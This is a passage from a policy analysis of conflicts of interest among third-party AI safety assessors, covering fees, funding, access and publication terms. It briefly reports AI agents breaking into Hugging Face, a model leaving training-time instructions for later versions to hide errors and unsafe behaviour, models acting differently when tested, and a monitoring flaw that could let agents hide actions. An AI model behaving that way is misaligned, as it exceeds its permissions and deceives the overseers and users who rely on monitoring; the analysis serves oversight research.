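Yue and Ingram found that the New York Clearing House Association, a consortium of commercial banks, overcame these problems. It encouraged its members to be prudent and helped to limit the loss of confidence during bank panics. It could inspect, punish and exclude members, and the banks had already worked together and belonged to a close community. If an AI consortium publicly expelled careless members, outsiders could learn something from who remained. Critics of self-regulation, however, complain that its punishments tend to be secret and mild.

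### Protecting an earlier verdict

An assessor's concern for its reputation can also make it less honest. Suppose it approved a developer's safeguards last year and now discovers that they never worked. Reporting the fault would mean admitting that its earlier assessment missed it.

The temptation to stay silent could be strong. In the invented example, an assessor that says nothing has a 10% chance of losing $40 million in fees, which is an expected loss of $4 million. If it confesses and its clients react as badly as they would to a scandal, it loses the full $40 million. It has a financial reason to confess only if an admission would lose it less than $4 million.

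Governments and customers can help by treating an assessor's quick correction as a sign of good work. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to state the assumptions they depend on, and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. An assessor could then change its verdict on an updated model without admitting a mistake. But it could also blame the update for something it should have caught earlier, so it needs to keep records that let others check whether the update was responsible. Rotating assessors also helps, because a new assessor has no past verdict to defend.

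### How fear of publicity hides evidence

The more damage a bad report can do, the more reason a developer has to keep evidence from the assessor. Homewood and colleagues describe legal as well as reputational risks. If a review shows that a company knew about a danger and didn't respond properly, plaintiffs could use it as evidence of negligence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise engineers to answer only the exact questions they are asked.

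Employees may also censor themselves. Some fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, and others don't believe that speaking up will change anything. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which groups could behave dishonestly when their members shared a reward, and suggest that releasing a model or raising the company's value could be such a reward. An engineer with shares in the developer could lose a lot of money if a damaging report delays a release.

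Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers. These make it safer for individuals to talk, but the developer still has its own reason to withhold documents. An assessor could publish its verdict while protecting the identity of its sources and the details of security weaknesses, rather than keep whole reports confidential, as INPO does.

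### Raising the chance of exposure

Repeating a random sample of assessments would make leniency riskier. In the earlier example, the assessor had $10 million to protect and a 10% chance of exposure. If an independent authority repeated one in four assessments, and each repeat had an 80% chance of revealing a lenient report, the total chance of exposure would rise to 28%, assuming the two routes to exposure are independent. The expected loss would rise to $11.2 million, more than the $10 million the assessor protects by being lenient. Repeating one in five would leave the expected loss at about $9.8 million, slightly too low to deter leniency.

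Second assessments would also reveal mistakes within months, before the model had changed much and while the people responsible were still in their jobs. The authority should choose which cases to reassess after the first assessors have finished, so that they can't save their careful work for those cases. The second assessors need the same evidence as the first, and should reach their own conclusions before reading the first report. Neither the developer nor the first assessor should choose the second assessors.

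Experts can honestly disagree about whether a test was hard enough, so a harsher second verdict doesn't prove that the first assessor was lenient. The authority has better grounds for suspicion if one assessor's verdicts are repeatedly milder than the second opinions. It should watch the second assessors too, since they could go easy on first assessors in return for the same treatment, as peer reviewers might.

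Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors. They also call for an "auditor of auditors" that could take away an auditor's accreditation. This would make an assessor's poor work more likely to be exposed and exposure more damaging, because an assessor without accreditation could lose all its clients at once.

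After a serious accident, investigators could examine what the assessor had seen and which tests it had skipped, as long as it had kept its working papers. This would make failures easier to trace. Random checks can catch failures before an accident, but they need experts, who are already scarce. To save effort, the authority could repeat only a randomly chosen part of each assessment, such as the biological weapons test, without telling the assessor in advance which part.

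## Who pays the assessor

Random re-checks make leniency riskier, but they don't remove the incentive for it, which is that the company under assessment usually chooses and pays its assessor. This arrangement, known as "auditee pays", is the norm in financial accounting and common in environmental inspection, and some AI developers now hire their assessors this way.

### How fees affect judgement

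AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, rules out fees that depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a good report, but the developer can still decide whom to hire next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC (2026) an assessor's worry about giving an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" An assessor paid $1 million for each yearly review, whatever it finds, would lose $9 million over the next nine years if the developer hired another assessor.

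Being paid by the developer can affect an assessor's judgement without the assessor noticing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An adequacy review involves many close calls, such as whether ten attempts at a task were enough to show what a model can do. An assessor that gives the developer the benefit of the doubt each time may reach a badly wrong conclusion while believing everything it writes. The factory auditors in Short and colleagues' study also reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit.

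Even if every assessor is honest, a developer can get a misleading result by choosing among them. Suppose three assessors weigh evidence differently, and each has a 30% chance of approving a borderline safety framework. A developer that picks one at random has a 30% chance of approval. If it can sound out all three before signing a contract, the chance that at least one is willing to approve rises to about 66%, assuming they judge independently (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Requiring developers to name every assessor they approached would expose some of this selection, because readers could ask why the developer didn't hire the other two.

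Developers who shop around for an assessor also tempt assessors to be more lenient. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, says there is ample evidence that rating agencies win business by overrating the debt of borrowers who shop around.

A developer can also reward an assessor through other work. Suppose a consulting firm earns $1 million from reviewing a developer's framework and $20 million from helping the developer sell its products. Even if the contract fixes the review fee in advance, the firm could lose the $20 million by offending the developer. Accenture is in a similar position because it both evaluates Anthropic and promotes its tools, although the sums are not public.

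After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act severely restricted the other services that US auditors could sell to companies they audit. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, the restrictions seem to have worked so far, but rating agencies still have a similar conflict. In 2015 Moody's earned $2.3 billion from its ratings business and $1.2 billion from other services.

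### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing assessors' incentives can make them more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and air emissions. The firm then sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

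On paper, the auditors faced strict controls. They needed a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm had to stop auditing a factory after three years in a row.

Nevertheless, the regulator, auditors and factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories that reported paying for an audit spent about 24,000 rupees on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently charging too little to have taken all the measurements.

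The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their study covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They placed 233 factories under new rules at random, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
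2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average remained 45,000.

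To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also re-checked some of the other factories without warning their auditors. Despite certification and compulsory rotation, these auditors had falsely reported readings as within the legal limit 29% of the time. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have looked suspicious.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

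The factories' average pollution also fell under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), according to a separate survey about six months after the last audit. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limits.

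Certifiers' findings carried less of a threat for US chemical plants, which may help to explain why third-party certification had no detectable effect there. If so, better-paid and better-chosen assessors will change what AI developers do only if someone acts on their reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so their experiment can't show what central payment alone would have achieved. To find out, they would have needed another group of factories that chose their own auditors while the fund paid.

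The researchers argue that the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe. If factories had still chosen their auditors, re-checks would have done little, because a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients. Random assignment wouldn't have helped if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements. The researchers have some evidence that linking pay to accuracy brought a further improvement, but it is weaker than a randomised comparison because they introduced the link for all the factories under the new rules at the same time.

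An authority could copy some of this for AI by assigning assessors and fixing their fees. It would have to draw assessors at random within each speciality, or it might send an expert on cyberattacks to judge a test for biological weapons. It would also have fewer assessors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the study's first year, while AI has a few dozen assessing organisations worldwide, many of which cover only one kind of risk.

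Linking pay to accuracy would be much harder. An engineer can check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney again, but a second expert's opinion of a developer's tests is still a judgement. An assessor whose pay depended on agreeing with that expert might write whatever it expected the expert to say.

### When a rating agency began charging borrowers

Investors once paid rating agencies for their ratings. According to Jiang and colleagues, Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, four years before Standard & Poor's did. During those four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

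*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P changed its policy.

| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | S&P's ratings compared with Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 1974 | Issuers | Investors | Lower |
| After S&P's change in 1974 | Issuers | Issuers | No different |

The comparison with Moody's is useful because any other change in 1974, such as one in the economy, would probably have affected both agencies. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer. One would expect this pattern if fees were influencing its judgement.

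But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies began charging issuers, they predicted defaults more accurately and sooner, relative to agencies that investors paid. One possible reason is that issuers share more information with an agency they have hired, although Jiang's comparison can't test this.

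A third study, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake. Better information alone doesn't easily explain this. Issuers' fees probably push ratings up, but an issuer-paid agency might still predict defaults better than an agency with no conflict of interest if it has better information.

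Lucas argues that ending payment by issuers would not by itself make credit ratings more accurate. Changing who pays an AI assessor might also disappoint if the reform didn't guarantee the assessor access to evidence, because a developer may be more open with an assessor it has hired than with one a fund has sent.

### Limits on revenue from one client

If developers keep paying assessors, a rule could at least prevent an assessor from depending on any one developer by capping the share of its income that comes from each. Brundage and colleagues want such a cap but don't specify the percentage.

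A cap on the share of revenue an assessor can receive from any one client determines how many clients it needs. If an assessor has six clients that all pay the same, each provides 16.7% of its revenue, so a 15% cap requires at least seven. In practice some clients pay more than others, so whether an assessor meets the cap depends on its largest client's share.

| Cap on revenue from one client | Clients needed if all pay the same | Clients needed if one pays three times as much as each of the others |
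|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 10 |
| 15% | 7 | 18 |
| 10% | 10 | 28 |

There may be too few leading developers for several assessors to meet a cap. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers nine companies. If each hired one assessor and all paid the same, a 15% cap would create a monopoly, because an assessor would need at least seven clients to meet it. No assessor could meet a 10% cap, which would require ten clients. If each company hired two assessors, the 18 contracts would be enough for two assessors with at least seven clients each, but not for three.

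Assessors could stay under a cap on the share of income from one client by taking other work, such as testing software for hospitals. That is much easier for a large accounting or consulting firm than for a nonprofit that specialises in advanced AI. A cap could therefore leave the market to firms that Homewood and colleagues rate as low on AI expertise. A new assessor would also exceed any cap when it signed its first client, so the rule would need to give newcomers a few years to comply.

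A cap on the share of a firm's revenue that comes from one client can still leave individual assessors dependent on that client. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million a year, which was far less than 10% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm would have easily met a 10% cap. But the partners who handled the Enron account probably depended on it much more than the firm did. A better rule would also limit the share of a lead assessor's own pay that could come from a single client.

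### How AI assessors pay their bills

METR doesn't accept payment for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*. For example, it didn't charge OpenAI for investigating how the company's AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. METR's income comes mainly from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled funds, with a small part from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

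In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. With this much money, METR can afford to turn down an assessment if a developer offers bad terms.

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI do give METR free tokens, though. Tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. METR describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An assessor needs tokens to evaluate a model, but tokens for its other projects are closer to a gift, because they save it money that it would otherwise have to raise.

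A developer could remove this distinction by giving assessors a fixed allowance for each evaluation and charging them the normal price for anything else. METR could also publish the market value of the tokens it receives from each company, so that outsiders could compare that value with its donations.

The evaluation firm Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market price, at least until better funding arrangements exist. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and does not accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation do not take part in evaluating it.

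These rules have some advantages over free work. An evaluator paid the market price receives no favour that the developer could withdraw, and the ban on grants stops the developer from giving it extra money. Fees can also support more evaluators than charity can. But the rules don't stop a developer from choosing someone else next year, which is the main way fees affect judgement. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 cover both METR and Apollo Research, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the company is working with assessors that have opposite policies on payment.

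Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluators itself, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. The company justified paying directly by citing the importance and urgency of the work. METR and other nonprofits plan to use their own money to try parts of the same approach at Anthropic, which could let outsiders compare evaluators the company pays for with those it doesn't.

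Some evaluators raise money from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Its chief executive told CNBC that it has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year. Investment can pay for staff before an evaluator has many customers, so it needn't accept the first contract a developer offers. But investors eventually expect a return, and an evaluator that earns it by selling services to AI developers is under pressure both to keep them happy and to grow. Investors may also own shares in a developer, so even an evaluator that took no money from developers could have owners who would lose money from a harsh report.

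### Whether donations remove dependence

METR argues in *Why donate?* that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. Its policy used to be looser. METR's founder said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

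The stricter rule removes an obvious source of influence, but donors can have their own ties to AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind AEF-1. He argues that many of them belong to a larger group of organisations that grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risks. He says these organisations are closely entangled with the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between them.

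Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) points out that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. An assessor could close much of this gap by asking large donors about such stakes and publishing the answers.

It is hard to predict which way donors would push an assessor. A donor with shares in a developer would prefer a mild report. One who gives because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by an alarming report, and more likely to give again. These pressures could cancel out, but an outsider can't assume they do. Bak-Coleman's evidence of ties doesn't show that any assessor changed a finding to please a donor.

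An assessor is safer with many donors than with one, for the same reason that it is safer with many clients. If its donors all gave equal amounts, it would need at least seven to keep each below a 15% cap. Few nonprofits come close to this. About $17 million of METR's earlier funding came through one initiative, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That was more than all the contributions METR received for 2024, though the initiative brings together several donors and such a grant may cover more than one year.

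Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and tests models, depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts from it of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI does publish every donation of $70,000 or more, so readers can see how much funding it would lose if Coefficient Giving stopped giving.

Donations also don't remove an assessor's need for access. METR said that its need for good relations with companies had influenced its 2026 assessment of risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For instance, it let companies withdraw without any public announcement and objected to relatively few of the cuts they wanted. None of the four companies had to pay METR a fee to have this influence. METR stands by its conclusions.

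An assessor funded by donations depends on its donors for money, though it still depends on developers in other ways. This is an improvement over fees from developers, because the donor usually isn't the company being judged. METR can publish a harsh report on Anthropic without losing a fee, and a donor who disliked the report could punish METR only by also withdrawing support for its other work.

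### Other ways to pay

Several arrangements would have someone other than the developer choose the assessor, pay the assessor, or do both, but each would also give the assessor someone new to please.

| Source of money | Who would select the assessor | Whom the assessor would have reason to please |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed developer | The developer | The developer |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Developers as a group |
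| Levy on developers | A regulator | The regulator |
| Insurers | The developer's insurer | The insurer |
| Customers | Customers or their representatives | The customers who pay most |
| Taxes | A government body | The government of the day |

The most detailed plan for a pooled fund comes from Tech Policy Press. Each developer would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as 0.05%. At that rate, the largest companies, which were spending $19 billion to $100 billion in 2025, would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies. The nonprofit would take advice from civil society as well as industry, partly to calm fears that competitors were using the fund to collude.

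Under this plan, a single developer couldn't punish an assessor by withholding a fee. But all the developers could still benefit from mild reports, and they could stop contributing if the reports became too harsh. In 2000, the US accountants' association stopped its own oversight board's reviews by withholding funding. The plan also relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own consortium, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. A binding contract to contribute for several years would make it harder for developers to cut off the fund, but a developer could still refuse to renew it.

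A levy solves this problem because the law forces developers to pay. A regulator would collect the money and hire the assessors, which is close to what the researchers did in Gujarat. The most serious objection is that a regulator has its own reputation to protect. If it had approved a developer's safeguards, a report that they never worked would embarrass the regulator too, and the regulator decides who gets the next contract. Assigning assessors by lottery could limit this power, but the regulator would still decide who could enter.

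Insurers have a more direct reason to want an accurate assessment, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. According to Tech Policy Press, more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. It grew into TÜV, a group of organisations that now inspect cars, medical devices and other products. An AI insurer could similarly choose the assessor and charge a developer less after a good report.

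But an AI disaster, unlike a boiler explosion, could cost far more than any insurer could pay. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $500 million would bear only 1% of the loss from a $50 billion disaster, and would pay for only enough assessment to protect its own $500 million. Insurers would also have little reason to care about harm for which courts don't hold the developer responsible. Tech Policy Press therefore says that strong liability laws would have to come first. Even with those laws, an insurer would be a better judge of common, moderate failures than of the catastrophes that safety frameworks mainly address.

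Customers could pay instead, as investors once paid rating agencies. A group of banks that use the same model might hire an assessor together and refuse to buy from any developer that denied it access. The banks might keep the report private, since other customers could read a published one for free. A more serious problem is that the people most at risk may not be customers. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its data or make expensive mistakes, but it has much less reason to pay to find out whether a stranger could use the model to make a biological weapon.

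Customers may also want a particular answer. A bank that has spent years building its systems around one model would lose money if an assessor declared the model unsafe. Investors can also have a preference, depending on whether they will gain or lose from a company's success. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study which found that clients' investment positions could bias the ratings participants gave to companies. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to examine the ratings closely. The researchers called their evidence preliminary, but it shows that an assessor can have a conflict of interest without taking money from the company it judges.

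Governments could pay assessors from taxes, and to some extent they already do. The UK's AI Security Institute supports METR, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help. Tax money doesn't depend on the developers' goodwill or on how much customers value safety, and it could support specialists who would struggle to find paying clients, such as those who test AI models for biological weapons risks.

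The main danger of government funding is political, because a government that wants its AI companies to grow quickly may not want to hear that one of them has broken its safety framework. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and is unwilling to slow an industry that is driving the economy. An assessor that relied on his administration for its yearly budget might hesitate to publish a report calling for a delay. A legislature could reduce the danger by guaranteeing several years of funding, though a later legislature could repeal the guarantee.

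Some of these weaknesses would matter less if an assessor had several sources of income. A levy might pay for a basic yearly review of every developer, and donors might pay for investigations that the regulator didn't want. A funder who disliked a report could then cut off only part of the assessor's income.

Governments could also begin with a smaller change, in which the developer still pays but an authority sets the fee and assigns the assessor. The developer would owe the fee whatever the verdict. This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient assessor, without a new tax or fund. Nobody has shown that it would work without the re-checks that accompanied it in Gujarat, so the authority should keep some of the fee to pay for them.

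## Who controls access and publication

An assessor that charges a developer nothing can still depend on it, because the developer decides what the assessor sees, which employees it may question, what it may publish and whether it may do another assessment.

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model for free in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) states at the top of its findings that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR explains that OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it, including the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Lawyers have a good reason to check that a report doesn't reveal trade secrets. Communications staff look after a company's image, so their approval is harder to justify. They may have changed nothing, but readers can't tell whether METR softened its wording to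 get the report approved.

METR also needs developers' cooperation for most of its evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and run. Anyone can also test the public version of ChatGPT, but only OpenAI can supply an unreleased model or the records of how it behaved in training.

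A developer that dislikes an assessor's report can share its next model with a different assessor without giving a reason, so it doesn't need to threaten the first one.

Partial access can be as misleading as no access. If a developer grants 18 of an assessor's 20 requests for evidence, the two it refuses might be for the raw results of a biological weapons test and managers' messages about those results. The assessor would then be unable to check the most important claim.

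### How far a verdict rests on the developer's word

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Whether it is possible now |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the developer, and the findings mainly concern a particular system | Yes, this is the best current practice |
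| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the developer's statements, with more attention to risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet |

An auditor could reach a damning conclusion at AAL-1 or a favourable one at AAL-4, so a high level doesn't mean that a developer is safe. The level matters most when the developer's own account is false or incomplete.

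Suppose a developer says its model did badly on a test for biological weapons risks. An assessor who reads only the developer's summary might notice weak reasoning, but would probably miss a false score. With the raw results, the assessor could recalculate the score. To rule out deception, the assessor would also have to know that the developer tested the same model it released and didn't hide a second test with a worse result. This is much harder than recalculating a score, because the assessor has to establish that no hidden test exists.

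Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* warns that the model may also mislead assessors. An AI system that can deceive people and recognise a test could behave well during evaluations and differently after release, and its chain of thought doesn't always reveal that it has noticed the test. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings. Without deeper access, it says, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it evaluates models for a living, but readers can judge its argument without trusting Apollo.

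Training records can matter for a similar reason. OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An assessor who could only query the finished model might never learn about those instructions.

### What assessors could see and say before November 2026

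When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report in 2025, it read the unredacted text and could comment publicly on the redactions. Readers of the public version could therefore hear from someone outside Anthropic who knew what was missing. This safeguard is useful and has little downside for the developer, which keeps its secrets but isn't the only judge of whether they matter.

However, even after reading the entire report, METR was still relying heavily on Anthropic's account, because the company had written the argument and chosen the evidence. Some errors can be found only by checking the records behind a report. A summary of Anthropic's staff survey, for example, would not have revealed the miscounted answer that METR found in a later review.

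OpenAI allowed a more direct investigation after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Mother Jones, the team was two METR staff members and a researcher from another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 working days between the three of them. METR didn't charge for its work.

The investigators had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A shortage of time can limit an inquiry even when the developer shares its files. The extra days also depended on OpenAI being willing to extend the invitation.

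Mother Jones describes the result as "not exactly a complete study". The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral observer, but it bases this criticism on limits that the investigators themselves disclosed.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents between July 21 and August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building.

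METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

Secrecy was partly justified here, since a detailed description could have helped someone evade the monitoring. But METR and Redwood also couldn't disclose on their own authority that OpenAI had made redactions. That restriction is much harder to defend, because saying that OpenAI removed a passage about monitoring would warn readers that the report may be incomplete while telling an attacker almost nothing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

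### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same level of access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for third-party assessments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they cover four areas. The first is assessing "safety cases", structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports such an argument and whether staff followed its conditions. Assessors would therefore do part of both an adequacy review and a compliance review. They would also check whether training rewards a model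 for deception or for getting around restrictions.

OpenAI also wants assessors to try to break through a model's safeguards against misuse with "grey box" access. This usually means knowing something about how a system works without seeing all of it. OpenAI wants tests of how AI agents behave under realistic restrictions, too.

Under these principles, a developer would have time to fix problems before the assessor published them and could request redactions. The delay makes sense when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use. It makes less sense when the assessor reports that the developer skipped a required test, because nobody can exploit a missed test and running it late doesn't change the fact that it was skipped.

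METR set out its terms in October, in a proposal for studying the worst plausible things a developer's AI agents might do. According to Mother Jones, METR said that assessors should ideally be able to use about as much of a developer's code and infrastructure as an employee who works on the same kind of problem. This would include the code for training models and the company's tools for running simulations.

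METR's wording is more useful than "employee-level access" because outsiders could check it. Employees' access varies, and a salesperson may see less of a model than a visiting evaluator does. A developer could instead name an internal team that studies the same problem as the assessor and publish lists of the systems each can open.

OpenAI's commitment came into question when it fired three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

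The article doesn't report why OpenAI fired the employees, and their fears about the promise aren't evidence of the reason. It therefore doesn't show whether the firings had anything to do with outside assessments. Whatever the reasons, the firings could discourage other staff from helping assessors. They also removed someone who knew what evaluators needed and where to find it, while OpenAI was preparing to invite more evaluators.

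Since making its pledge, Anthropic has arranged for teams from METR and Accenture to work inside the company. METR's employee-like access seems closest to what Anthropic promised. To judge how close it is, outsiders would need to know which systems METR can open, whom it can question, and whether it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Those resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

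The four assessors have quite different jobs and terms. Apollo and Transluce have explained theirs in the most detail.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against the company, and would it notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? |
| Time inside OpenAI | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, starting in early December |
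| Staff it may question | Those OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others | Interviews aren't among the forms of access it lists |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
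| Payment | It generally charges the market price for its work | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for its staff to investigate at OpenAI: whether training gives models a reason to subvert their own safeguards or those of later models, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred inside the company, and whether reasoning about it would be detectable. UA.News reports that OpenAI will provide code, data, training results and a way to question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed in advance which claims, models and periods Apollo can examine.

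Apollo has helped OpenAI test training methods meant to prevent models from scheming, and the two have studied how models behave when they know they're being observed. That experience should help Apollo spot weak evidence. It also creates a mild self-review threat, because an honest assessment of OpenAI's training might expose something their joint work missed.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will review selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a veto over individuals could also let a developer keep out a known critic. Publishing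 how many candidates the developer rejected, and on which grounds, would make the veto harder to abuse.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In its final report, Transluce will list what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

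OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second assessment. OpenAI could settle the terms of the second assessment before it reads the first report, which would remove much of Transluce's reason to soften the report.

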